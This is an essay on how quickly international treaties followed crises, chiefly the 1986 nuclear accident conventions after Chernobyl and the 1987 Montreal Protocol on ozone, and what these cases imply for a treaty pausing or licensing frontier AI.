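# Fast international treaties after a crisis, and what they imply for pausing AI

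## What makes a treaty fast and a crisis salient

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties with many parties take years to negotiate and more years to take effect, but a few have come quickly after an alarming event or discovery. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in April 1986. In September 1987, a little over two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the layer.

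These cases interest people who work on AI governance because many of them expect governments to accept binding international limits on frontier AI only after a visible failure or shock. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A pause would halt the training of AI models above an agreed limit, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Licensing would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Either measure could use a compute threshold, a limit stated as the number of calculations used to train a model. Whether the treaties of the 1980s are any guide here depends on what "fast" means and which events count as a crisis.

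### From mandate to entry into force

Before states negotiate a treaty's wording, they have to agree on a mandate, which sets out what the talks will cover, who will take part and which body will host them. This can take longer than the talks themselves. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, gives the example of air pollution that drifts across borders. The Nordic countries raised it with the United Kingdom in the 1960s, then took it to the Council of Europe, to the OECD (a group of mostly Western economies), and finally to two bodies with members on both sides of the Cold War, where states adopted a convention in 1979. An existing organisation can shorten this stage because it already has procedures for agreeing a mandate and staff to prepare and translate documents. The cost of preparing and translating them rises steeply with the number of states taking part.

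Negotiators on environmental treaties mostly work by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects strongly enough to block the text. Delegates bracket disputed passages and resolve the objections one at a time. Indifferent states count as agreeing, but a determined state can hold up the negotiations.

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines the formal steps that come next. Adoption fixes the form and content of the text. At a conference, this takes a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed is not yet bound by it but must not defeat its purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty becomes binding on the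 states that have consented when it enters into force, typically once a fixed number have done so. Some treaties also require that states of a certain kind be among them.

A treaty can take more than a decade to enter into force after it is adopted. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was adopted in 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. A companion convention adopted in 1986 had still not entered into force in 1999.

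Negotiators can also split the work between a general treaty, called a framework convention, and later treaties under it, called protocols, which set binding limits. *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) notes that the law contains no fixed model for this, but the framework usually sets out objectives, broad commitments and a system of governance, and leaves the detail to protocols. According to the United Nations guide, such protocols make treaties simpler and quicker to conclude. Its example is ozone, where a framework convention of 1985 preceded the Montreal Protocol. The first treaty obliges states to do little, but those that would refuse a hard limit can still join it, and later talks open with the forum and procedures already in place.

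### Three clocks

How fast a treaty was made depends on when the count starts. At least three starting points are defensible, and the ozone case has a date for each. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down ozone high in the atmosphere. In May 1985 researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Formal talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, and delegates adopted the text on 16 September 1987.

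| Clock | Starts with | Ozone date | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning clock | The first expert warning | June 1974 | About 13 years |
| Event clock | The salient event | May 1985 | About 28 months |
| Talks clock | The opening of formal talks | December 1986 | About 9 months |

So the Montreal Protocol took either thirteen years or nine months, depending on when the count starts. Writers can accurately cite it to show that diplomacy is hopelessly slow or that it can be fast.

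Measuring from the start of talks probably makes the diplomats look faster than any other measure does. Governments had started negotiating the framework convention in 1982 and adopted it in March 1985, two months before the Antarctic paper appeared. Counting from 1982 lengthens the talks from nine months to more than five years. Ending the count when the protocol entered into force, on 1 January 1989, adds over fifteen months to every row of the table. Gehring reports that only 25 of the 58 states at the conference signed immediately, along with the European Community, though this group included most of the major polluters.

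The claim that a crisis can produce a quick treaty relies on the event clock, which counts time from the event and is biased because it leaves out whatever people did before. In the ozone case, they had already spent more than a decade on research and argument and had agreed a framework convention. Anyone who hopes to repeat the 28 months needs to know how much of that earlier work the speed depended on.

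### Depth

A treaty can also be fast because it requires little of states. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a treaty's depth as how much it changes states' behavior from what it would have been without the treaty. For a pollution treaty, depth is the difference between the pollution it allows and the pollution that would have occurred anyway. Nobody can observe the second amount, so they suggest using the level at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and concede that either estimate is crude.

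Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals and a rival district has not, yet their orchestras play equally few wrong notes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have picked easier pieces. States choose treaties in much the same way, so a good compliance record may only show that the obligations were light.

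A small model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two states would each keep tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty, and they agree to cut them. Either can gain for one period by cheating, after which the other suspends the deal for a while. Let G be the one-off gain from cheating, L the cheater's loss in each period of suspension, T the number of periods the suspension lasts, and δ the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. Cheating does not pay as long as

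G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so the sum in brackets stays below 19 however long the suspension lasts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping the deal, so the suspension has to be longer. A 5 percent cut needs a suspension of two periods. Even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

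The paper accepts that shallow treaties can still be worth having. A duty to warn neighbouring countries about an accident, for example, may save lives with almost no burden on anyone. But the speed of a shallow treaty is weak evidence about how long a deep one would take, and a pause on frontier AI would be deep by any estimate, because it would stop companies from doing what they are otherwise investing heavily to do.

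### Crises, warning shots and risk awareness moments

A salient crisis is an event or discovery that makes a risk vivid to the public and to governments at the same time. It doesn't have to cause immediate harm. The Antarctic paper, for example, reported a set of measurements.

A warning shot is an event that reveals a larger future danger without being a global catastrophe itself, whether or not the public notices it. The ozone hole was both a salient crisis and a warning shot. An alarming laboratory result that only specialists read about could be a warning shot without being a salient crisis, and an oil spill could fill the news for weeks without revealing a danger much larger than another spill.

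The third term, "risk awareness moment", comes from Oliver Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), a post for the research group Rethink Priorities. Guest defines it as a point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high among the relevant audiences that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". Extreme risks are those at the level of a global catastrophe or worse. Extreme measures are ones that would have been politically unthinkable before, or that carry a heavy and obvious burden, which Guest pictures as costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

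This describes a state of opinion, and Guest leaves open how people reach it. A disaster could cause it, but so could a book, and concern could rise suddenly or gradually. Who needs to be worried depends on the measure. An agreement among AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried, whereas national regulation needs officials and perhaps voters. Some groups may never become worried enough, for instance if AI progresses so quickly that the public has no time to change its mind.

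Guest gives three reasons why even a very alarmed government might not do enough. The necessary measures may be too hard to put in place in the time left. People who recognize how dangerous advanced AI could be may also recognize how useful it could be, and decide to take the risk. And states may fail to cooperate, for example if the United States and China each fear that the other would break a deal to limit training. Guest wrote the post quickly and did not check its historical examples, so the post is more useful for its definition than as evidence that such moments occur.

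### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why attention alone is not enough in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He saw three separate "streams" that run at their own pace and have to meet, as *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains. He rejected the idea that a government notices a problem, commissions options and then chooses the best.

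In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, often because of a dramatic event. That attention fades quickly unless the event reinforces a worry people already had. It may also last only where policymakers know a solution exists.

Solutions, which develop in the policy stream, usually take much longer. Specialists propose ideas, amend them and propose them again. Kingdon compared this process to natural selection, in passages that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces. The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to specialists, the public and elected officials. Since this process can take years and attention may last only weeks, someone has to develop the solution in advance. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" keep a favoured solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

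The politics stream covers motive and opportunity, including the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes of government. When all three streams meet, a policy window opens, but most windows close before anyone uses them. In *Policy Windows*, Hudson quotes Kingdon's comparison with a space launch, where a crew that misses its slot has to wait for the next alignment.

Preparing for a crisis doesn't guarantee the right response. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht complains that AI policy people defend politically hopeless proposals by pointing to some future shock that will make them popular. Leicht also recalls the case of France, which heeded the alarm but built outdated border fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940.

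Kingdon's framework has weaknesses. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the complaint that scholars use its terms without agreeing on what they mean, and they are among those trying to turn it into testable hypotheses. If an analyst identifies a window only by the fact that policy changed, the theory can explain any outcome. Kingdon also based the framework on the US federal government. Researchers have since applied it in dozens of countries and to the European Union, but a treaty requires more than a domestic law because the streams have to meet in several capitals at roughly the same time. The framework works best here as a checklist of what might be missing after a crisis, and it does not predict how long a treaty will take.

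### The conditions to examine

Writers who compare fast and slow treaties tend to cite the same few features. Immediacy means that the harm is happening now or is visibly close, and people can perceive it. Health linkage is a short, understandable causal chain from the problem to illness or death among ordinary people. For example, less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer. A sympathetic target is a human or animal victim that much of the public wants to protect, such as a whale or a child who steps on a landmine.

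The less visible conditions affect what governments can do once they care. A cheap substitute lets people give up something harmful while keeping most of its benefits, as when refrigerators can use a different coolant. A ready institution already has the expertise, members and procedures to convene states and draft a text. Clear attribution means the evidence ties the harm to a cause that few can dispute. Investigators could trace the 1986 fallout to the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, whereas governments disputed the origin of Covid-19.

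The list almost entirely leaves out politics, one of Kingdon's three streams. Immediacy, health linkage, sympathetic targets and clear attribution help a problem win attention, and substitutes and institutions supply a solution. But a crisis could meet all six conditions and still produce no treaty if the most important governments were rivals, each convinced that it would lose by holding back.

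## Immediacy: the nuclear accident conventions of 1986

Writers who explain fast treaties by immediacy tend to conflate harm that is close in time, harm that people can perceive, and harm that has already crossed a border and caused losses for governments other than the one responsible. A harm can have some of these features without the others. A mine collapse is sudden and visible but stays inside one country, while acid rain can drift over borders for years before anyone notices.

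The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, combined all three, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. The danger was only partly perceptible, though, because nobody can see or smell fallout, and people outside the Soviet Union learned of it from instruments.

### From the explosion to entry into force

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged an accident only after Swedish pressure, as The Option Space recounts in a post on warning shots and AI governance. By September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the accident had killed 31 people, all Soviet plant workers and firefighters. West European governments estimated their own losses at hundreds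 of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food. The measurable harm abroad in those first months was therefore mostly economic, though people also feared later illness.

Governments took the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated organisation whose 113 member states included the Soviet Union. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the dates below and a record of the last day of drafting. Australia proposed two agreements in early May, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on emergency assistance. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime for safe nuclear power. The agency's Board of Governors ordered the drafting on 21 May. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts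 by consensus.

Ten days later, Soviet experts briefed foreign specialists on the accident at a review meeting in Vienna, and the agency's members later passed a resolution thanking them for the briefing. The members adopted both conventions on 26 September at a special session of the General Conference, and 50 states signed at once. The Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*), and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987 (Zvon, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency*, 1986).

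The event clock therefore gives five months. The Los Angeles Times wrote of four, which is roughly the time from the Board's decision to adoption, and the talks clock gives less than ten weeks. Entry into force came quickly partly because the notification treaty needed the consent of only three states, and a state could consent just by signing. The Argentine expert found such a small number worrying. The United States, for one, still had to put both treaties to its Senate. Membership of the notification treaty has since grown to 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

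### What the conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The state responsible for the facility must notify the IAEA and the states at risk "forthwith". It must then supply any data it has that could help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the composition of the release, the weather and monitoring results. Every party must also keep a contact point available around the clock.

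The Assistance Convention sets up a procedure for asking for help. A state that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help, but it may refuse. The treaty also settles matters that would otherwise delay a rescue, such as who directs the foreign teams, who pays, and whether local police can arrest team members.

Neither treaty requires any state to build, run or close a reactor differently, sets safety standards, or makes a state liable for damage abroad, although liability was what the countries with ruined crops had most reason to want. The Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation, arguing that the foreign food restrictions had been unnecessary. Luxembourg's expert complained that under the assistance treaty a country that had caused an accident could help its victims and then bill them for the help. States can opt out of binding dispute settlement, and any party to the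 notification treaty can leave it with a year's notice.

The hardest argument in Vienna was over nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted states to report every accident that could send radiation abroad, whatever its source. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had orders to oppose any explicit or implicit mention of weapons. The compromise was a one-sentence article under which states "may" report accidents that the treaty doesn't require them to report. Spain had threatened to stay out of the treaty and Iran had threatened to block consensus, but both gave way, as did India's expert, while calling the drafts "flawed by congenital defects". The five states with nuclear weapons promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

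A less obvious weakness, which the Dutch expert pointed out, is that the state where an accident happens decides, at least at first, whether the release could reach another country and whether it would matter there, and therefore whether the accident is reportable. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed making any accident reportable if it was serious enough for a government to take emergency measures for its own population. Such measures are much harder to deny, but the negotiators didn't adopt the proposal.

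Boris Shcherbina, the Soviet deputy premier who led the official investigation of Chernobyl, the accident that prompted the treaty, said his government had delayed because it misjudged the scale of the accident and didn't realise that contamination would leave the country. A government that believed contamination would stay within its borders, or claimed to, would still have had an excuse under the treaty. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference the treaty would have made in April, he answered only that an obligation is different from a guideline.

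By the measure of Downs and colleagues, then, the conventions were shallow, since the duties they imposed cost little. Brazil's expert welcomed the texts' lack of financial implications, and Belgium's wanted the agency to get no extra money for carrying them out. Still, a government inclined to hide an accident would have to behave differently, and Sweden's expert noted that no earlier multilateral treaty had contained binding duties of this kind.

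Many governments also had a positive reason to sign, because the conventions offered a way to reassure the public while keeping the reactors. Italy's expert said that his country could hardly go on developing nuclear power without public support, and one delegate at the special session said that the future of the industry was at stake. Governments would not have had this reason to sign a treaty that restricted the industry.

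### The treaty that took eight years

Binding rules on how states run their reactors took much longer. *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said that the United States was resisting binding standards, arguing that negotiators would tend to settle on the lowest common denominator. Blix thought states could perhaps turn some existing standards into general minimum rules, but nobody had made a specific proposal.

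Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. Its preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. Parties review each other's reports on their own performance, but a bad review carries no penalty. So even this slower treaty left most control with national governments.

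Both results followed the same accident and came out of the same agency. They began with the same immediacy, although it faded as the years passed, but they differed in subject. A duty to warn applies to a government only on the rare occasions when something goes wrong, whereas a safety standard applies to every reactor it runs. This is one of the cleanest historical comparisons of shallow and deep treaties, though the Cold War ended partway through, which makes the difference in timing harder to interpret.

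### Preparation before 1986

The experts who met in July had plenty of existing material to draw on. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Board had told them to take account of two sets of guidelines that the agency had already published. One, from January 1984, dealt with emergency assistance. The other was the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which specialists from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had worked out in May 1984.

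The second document reads like a first draft of the treaty, to which the drafters of 1986 mainly added the legal obligation. It recommended that states treat an event as reportable if radioactive material might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", a phrase the treaty's first article also uses. The fifth article repeats, almost item by item, the document's list of what to tell neighbouring states (the facility, the time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather, the monitoring results, the protective measures). The document also included the round-the-clock contact points.

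Efforts to get countries to agree on such things in advance began even earlier. According to Watanabe's overview of the IAEA's legal work, the agency and four Nordic states signed an agreement in 1963 to help each other after radiation accidents. The next year the General Conference asked the Board to encourage more such agreements, and in 1967 the agency sent out model texts. By the autumn of 1986 the Nordic agreement was still the only one the agency and its members had concluded. The United States proposed action again in 1981. Its expert recalled this in Vienna and said that other governments had not been ready until the preceding few months.

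The warning period for the two conventions therefore starts somewhere between 1963 and 1981. Like the Montreal Protocol, they came soon after the event but years after the first proposal. After Chernobyl, governments turned existing advice into law, and the same delegates probably could not have produced a convention on a new subject in four weeks.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The accident also caused intense public reaction in Japan and demonstrations in West Germany. No treaty followed, but The Option Space describes a burst of reform in the United States and some voluntary steps at the IAEA, including a service, begun in 1982, that reviews a plant's safety when its government asks.

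The Option Space's explanation is that Three Mile Island exposed failures in American regulation, whereas Chernobyl exposed a gap in international law. But the same gap existed in 1979, when no worldwide treaty would have obliged the United States to warn Canada if the reactor had released a large radioactive cloud. The gap did no harm because there was no such release, and the American proposal of 1981 shows that pointing out the gap was not enough to get a treaty. Three Mile Island was immediate in time and in people's perceptions, so those two kinds of immediacy could not produce a treaty by themselves. The accident probably did help to produce the guidelines, which an unsigned account, *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, traces to the agency's rethink afterward.

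In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. Governments responded almost as quickly as in 1986 and had the same agency, the IAEA, to work through, but they agreed only to a non-binding action plan, which IAEA members endorsed in September 2011.

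| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at the time | Little radiation, much fear | Deaths, evacuation, fallout | Evacuation, fallout |
| Serious harm abroad | No | Yes | Little |
| Worldwide duty to warn neighbours | None | None | In force since 1986 |
| International result | Voluntary measures | Two conventions | Non-binding plan |

Two explanations fit Fukushima about equally well. Most of the fallout landed on Japan or in the Pacific, so few foreign governments had losses to complain about. The conventions of 1986 had also already covered notification and assistance, where agreement was easy. That left the safety of each country's own reactors, on which governments had always been reluctant to accept binding rules. After the accident, Switzerland proposed strengthening the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties adopted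 a non-binding declaration instead. That outcome suggests that politics mattered too, since governments had a proposal and turned it down.

The three accidents differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate a single cause. Harm across a border looks close to necessary for the speed of 1986. It also fits what governments agreed to, since the duty to warn applies only when radiation may leave the country. But it doesn't look sufficient, because governments spent years failing to agree on safety standards even though Chernobyl's fallout had crossed borders.

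### How much the IAEA explains

The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, governments would probably have needed years to agree on the conventions. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference called by Western states, and Western states might have distrusted one called by Moscow. Among the alternatives, any of the five permanent members could have vetoed action in the Security Council, the General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise, and the OECD did not include the Soviet Union. The IAEA had members from both blocs and a staff who knew reactors and could draft treaties.

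Participants also credited the agency. Australia's expert called the Secretariat's drafts invaluable, and at the special session Belgium's delegate praised the agency for getting two conventions drafted in a very short time. Chile's expert said the final texts were more comprehensive than those first drafts, so the delegates did more than approve the staff's work.

Still, the counterfactual rests on weak comparisons. The Option Space cites the nine years that governments spent negotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea, but acknowledges that this treaty, which covers everything from fishing to the seabed, was more complex. It also mentions the treaty banning landmines, which sympathetic governments negotiated in 14 months outside the standing disarmament forum.

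A better test is a cross-border disaster in an industry that had no such agency. On 1 November 1986, five weeks after the Vienna session, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel washed toxic chemicals into the Rhine and killed fish far downstream in other countries. Belgium's delegate had just suggested the nuclear conventions as a model for the chemical industry. European governments adopted a convention on industrial accidents in March 1992, more than five years after the fire. That convention is deeper than the nuclear ones because it also covers prevention, so the lack of an agency can explain only part of the delay.

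The harder problem for the argument is that the IAEA already existed in 1967, when its model agreements attracted almost no interest, and in 1981, when the American proposal failed. It also existed after both of the other accidents. Its existence can't explain by itself why governments agreed to the conventions when they did. Hungary's delegate made much the same point at the special session, calling it sad that governments had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

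A Chatham House study of how crises might affect AI governance credits both the agency as a venue and the cross-border threat to life. It also finds that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. The dates from 1986 support this. The accident made governments want a treaty they had declined for two decades, and they needed only months largely because the agency already had guidelines agreed by Soviet and American experts. Neither the accident nor the agency would have been enough if the drafts had imposed heavier duties on states. The one serious threat to consensus in Vienna came over military secrecy, where the proposed duty would have begun to burden powerful states, and the experts resolved it by making that part optional.

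## Health linkage: ozone depletion and nuclear fallout

When governments met in Vienna after Chernobyl, farmers in several countries had already lost crops to the fallout. The ozone negotiators of 1987 were working from a forecast, and could not identify anyone whom ozone loss had made ill. The forecast rested on a short causal chain, in which chemicals from products such as spray cans thinned the ozone layer and let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nuclear testing had a similarly short link to health, because fallout from bomb tests contaminated the milk that children drank. This contamination preceded the 1963 treaty in which three governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

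### From a spray can to skin cancer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked like ideal industrial chemicals because they are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland identified the stability as the problem. Almost all other gases break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, told the US Senate that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where some last for more than a century (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). Solar radiation eventually breaks them apart and releases chlorine.

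A year earlier two scientists at the University of Michigan, who were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets, had concluded that chlorine at that height would set off a chain reaction. In its simplest form it has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's UV-B, the part of ultraviolet light that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer and cataracts over a lifetime of exposure.

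The US Environmental Protection Agency has a model that puts numbers on this chain, which it describes in the EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020). In the last step, the incidence of a disease depends on a person's cumulative UV dose raised to a fixed power:

incidence ∝ (dose)ᵇ

*Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates* (Lee-Taylor, Hu et al., 2026) gives the values of b. For squamous cell carcinoma, a common and usually curable skin cancer, b is as high as 2.8, a figure from experiments on hairless mice. At that value, 1 percent more UV produces nearly 3 percent more cases. For melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, b is between 0.5 and 0.6, plus or minus 0.4. The link between UV and melanoma, which leads to most of the deaths, is therefore among the least certain parts of the chain.

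### From the aerosol bans to the protocol

Benedick said in a 2001 address to physicists that millions of Americans stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, and that the market collapsed before any regulation existed. It helped that roll-on deodorants and pump sprays were already in the shops. The US government proposed a ban on most CFC sprays in 1977 and issued the final rules in 1978, and Canada and several Nordic countries also restricted them. In 1977 Congress also authorised the EPA to regulate, without proof of harm, any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health.

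The European Community was the main opponent of international controls, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted them. The Vienna Convention, the framework treaty adopted in March 1985, therefore covered only research, monitoring and cooperation. The lack of controls disappointed many people, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. But the delegates also passed a resolution that urged states to limit their CFC emissions in the meantime and authorised a conference to adopt a protocol, if possible in 1987.

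Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from Halley Bay. Ozone there in early spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. According to Benedick, the team had hesitated to publish such an extraordinary result. Satellites had passed over the same region, but their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. Scientists later understood that the loss came abruptly because chlorine over Antarctica had no visible effect until it had roughly tripled from its natural level and passed about two parts per billion, when the seasonal collapse began.

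The original Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It required industrialised countries to freeze their CFC use at 1986 levels and then halve it in stages. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years. Governments then tightened the limits twice in five years.

| Agreed at | CFCs in industrialised countries | Halons in industrialised countries |
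|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | Frozen at the 1986 level from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Phased out by 2000 | Phased out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phased out by 1996 | Phased out by 1994 |

The later phase-outs allowed exceptions for some essential uses. Over time, governments extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

People often greatly overstate how many countries first signed the ozone treaty. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology, published a podcast episode on what the treaty could teach us about AI. According to the episode's notes, "all 198 UN member nations" came to Montreal to sign in 1987. A correction below the notes changes the presenter's figure of 190 signatories to 198, which is even less accurate. The UN had 159 members in 1987 and has 193 now. The treaty has 198 parties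 today, including the European Union and a few other non-members of the UN.

The EPA counts 24 countries and the European Community as the original signatories, one country fewer than Gehring's count. By the time the protocol entered into force, there were 46. The International Science Council notes that the protocol at first focused on the industrialised countries that used the most CFCs, and that developing countries ratified it over the following years. So a fairly small group of countries agreed quickly, and near-universal membership took another two decades.

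### The harm avoided and the harm that occurred

The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol in its current, stricter form will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer and 63 million cases of cataract among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. The estimate is relative to a world in which nobody limited ozone-depleting chemicals. The original 1987 protocol would have prevented about 213 million of those cancers and one million of those deaths. Later changes to the protocol account for the remaining 230 million cancers and 1.3 million deaths.

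These figures are so large partly because they cover more than two centuries of births, and partly because ozone loss would have been severe without the Montreal Protocol. *Ozone past and future*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, describes a simulation of that outcome by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2065. The midday UV index in summer rises from about 10 to more than 30 across most of the United States, and people get sunburned in five to seven minutes.

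The EPA's model assumes that people would keep spending as much time in the sun as they do now. If people burned in six minutes, many would cover up or stay indoors, so the model's estimate of cancers is probably too high, but it leaves out how much worse life would be if people had to avoid the sun.

The harm that did occur is much smaller. Lee-Taylor and colleagues estimate that ozone depletion raised the incidence of melanoma by less than 1 percent, and of squamous cell carcinoma by less than 5 percent, in both the United States and Australia. With b at 2.8, a 5 percent rise in cases corresponds to a lifetime UV dose less than 2 percent higher. By comparison, Australians receive about 24 percent more UV than Americans, mainly because they live closer to the equator. The extra UV was greatest in the 1990s and the resulting disease peaks several decades later, so no doctor or cancer registry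 could have detected that disease in 1987.

Benedick testified that during the talks nobody had found an increase in UV-B radiation at the ground, and that the few existing measurements showed a decrease. Thirty years of records showed no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most of the negotiators' citizens lived.

The uncertainty in the science is easy to forget in hindsight. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, lists solid and "little contested" science among the reasons for the treaty's success. Benedick, who had to argue the case, remembered speculative theories and models whose predictions changed with every refinement. Yet in his 2001 address he also said the consequences of ozone depletion had been "strikingly clear" to the negotiators. The two statements are compatible because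 governments disagreed about how much ozone would disappear, but few people disputed what would happen to human skin if it did.

### Shields, sunglasses and public understanding

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar asks why the ozone hole worried the public in a way that climate change had not. He assumes that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more, since knowledge grows much faster than anyone can absorb it. He gives two reasons why ozone was an exception.

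The first is that people could understand it through what he calls bridging metaphors, images they already knew from popular culture. According to a Vice article on his work, the media routinely described the ozone layer as a shield, like the ones around the spaceships in *Star Trek*, and audiences knew what happens when the shields fail. The second is that ozone loss became a "hot crisis", a risk that seemed immediate, concrete and relevant to everyday life. People could talk about it, buy sunscreen and change their deodorant. The greenhouse effect had no familiar image like this, and there was no single thing people could do about it.

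Ungar's argument is plausible, but the metaphor may have alarmed people more than it informed them. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, reports that eight out of ten Spaniards wrongly believe the ozone hole is the main physical cause of climate change. People remembered the image of a hole well enough to attach it to a different problem. This may not matter much for a treaty, because voters worried about skin cancer can press their government to act without being able to explain the chemistry.

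Spray-can sales also began to collapse about a decade before anyone had heard of an ozone hole. The link to skin cancer was enough to change what Americans bought, at least when switching cost them almost nothing.

Washington in 1987 offers the clearest sign that the health argument also worked on a government. Late in the negotiations, Benedick recalled, opponents of controls inside the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and have him dismissed. Their position was hard to defend once they had to say how ordinary people should cope with a thinner ozone layer. They suggested cowboy hats and sunglasses, and Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed them. The backlash eventually led President Reagan to confirm that he wanted strong controls.

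Outside the United States, the health linkage explains much less. Europeans are as vulnerable to ultraviolet light as Americans, so the risk of skin cancer can't explain why the European Community led the opposition. Benedick attributes the Community's position to its chemical companies, whose executives sometimes sat on official delegations, and he recalls finding a Community instruction drafted on one company's letterhead. An Indian diplomat told him early on that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The remark was partly about who used CFCs, but the skin cancer argument also had less force in India, because dark skin is less sensitive to UV.

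### Whether the ozone hole drove the treaty

Benedick told the Senate that, during the negotiations, most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, because it didn't fit the models and might have had a natural cause. He called the protocol preventive action and contrasted it with earlier environmental agreements, which had responded to harm that had already happened. His account is difficult to reconcile with the usual one, in which scientists found the hole and governments responded with a treaty two years later. IISD, for example, writes that the discovery spurred governments to adopt controls.

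According to this account, the delegates had to largely set aside the ozone hole and argue about slow, worldwide depletion. The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at their existing level, and the argument for controls depended on emissions continuing to grow.

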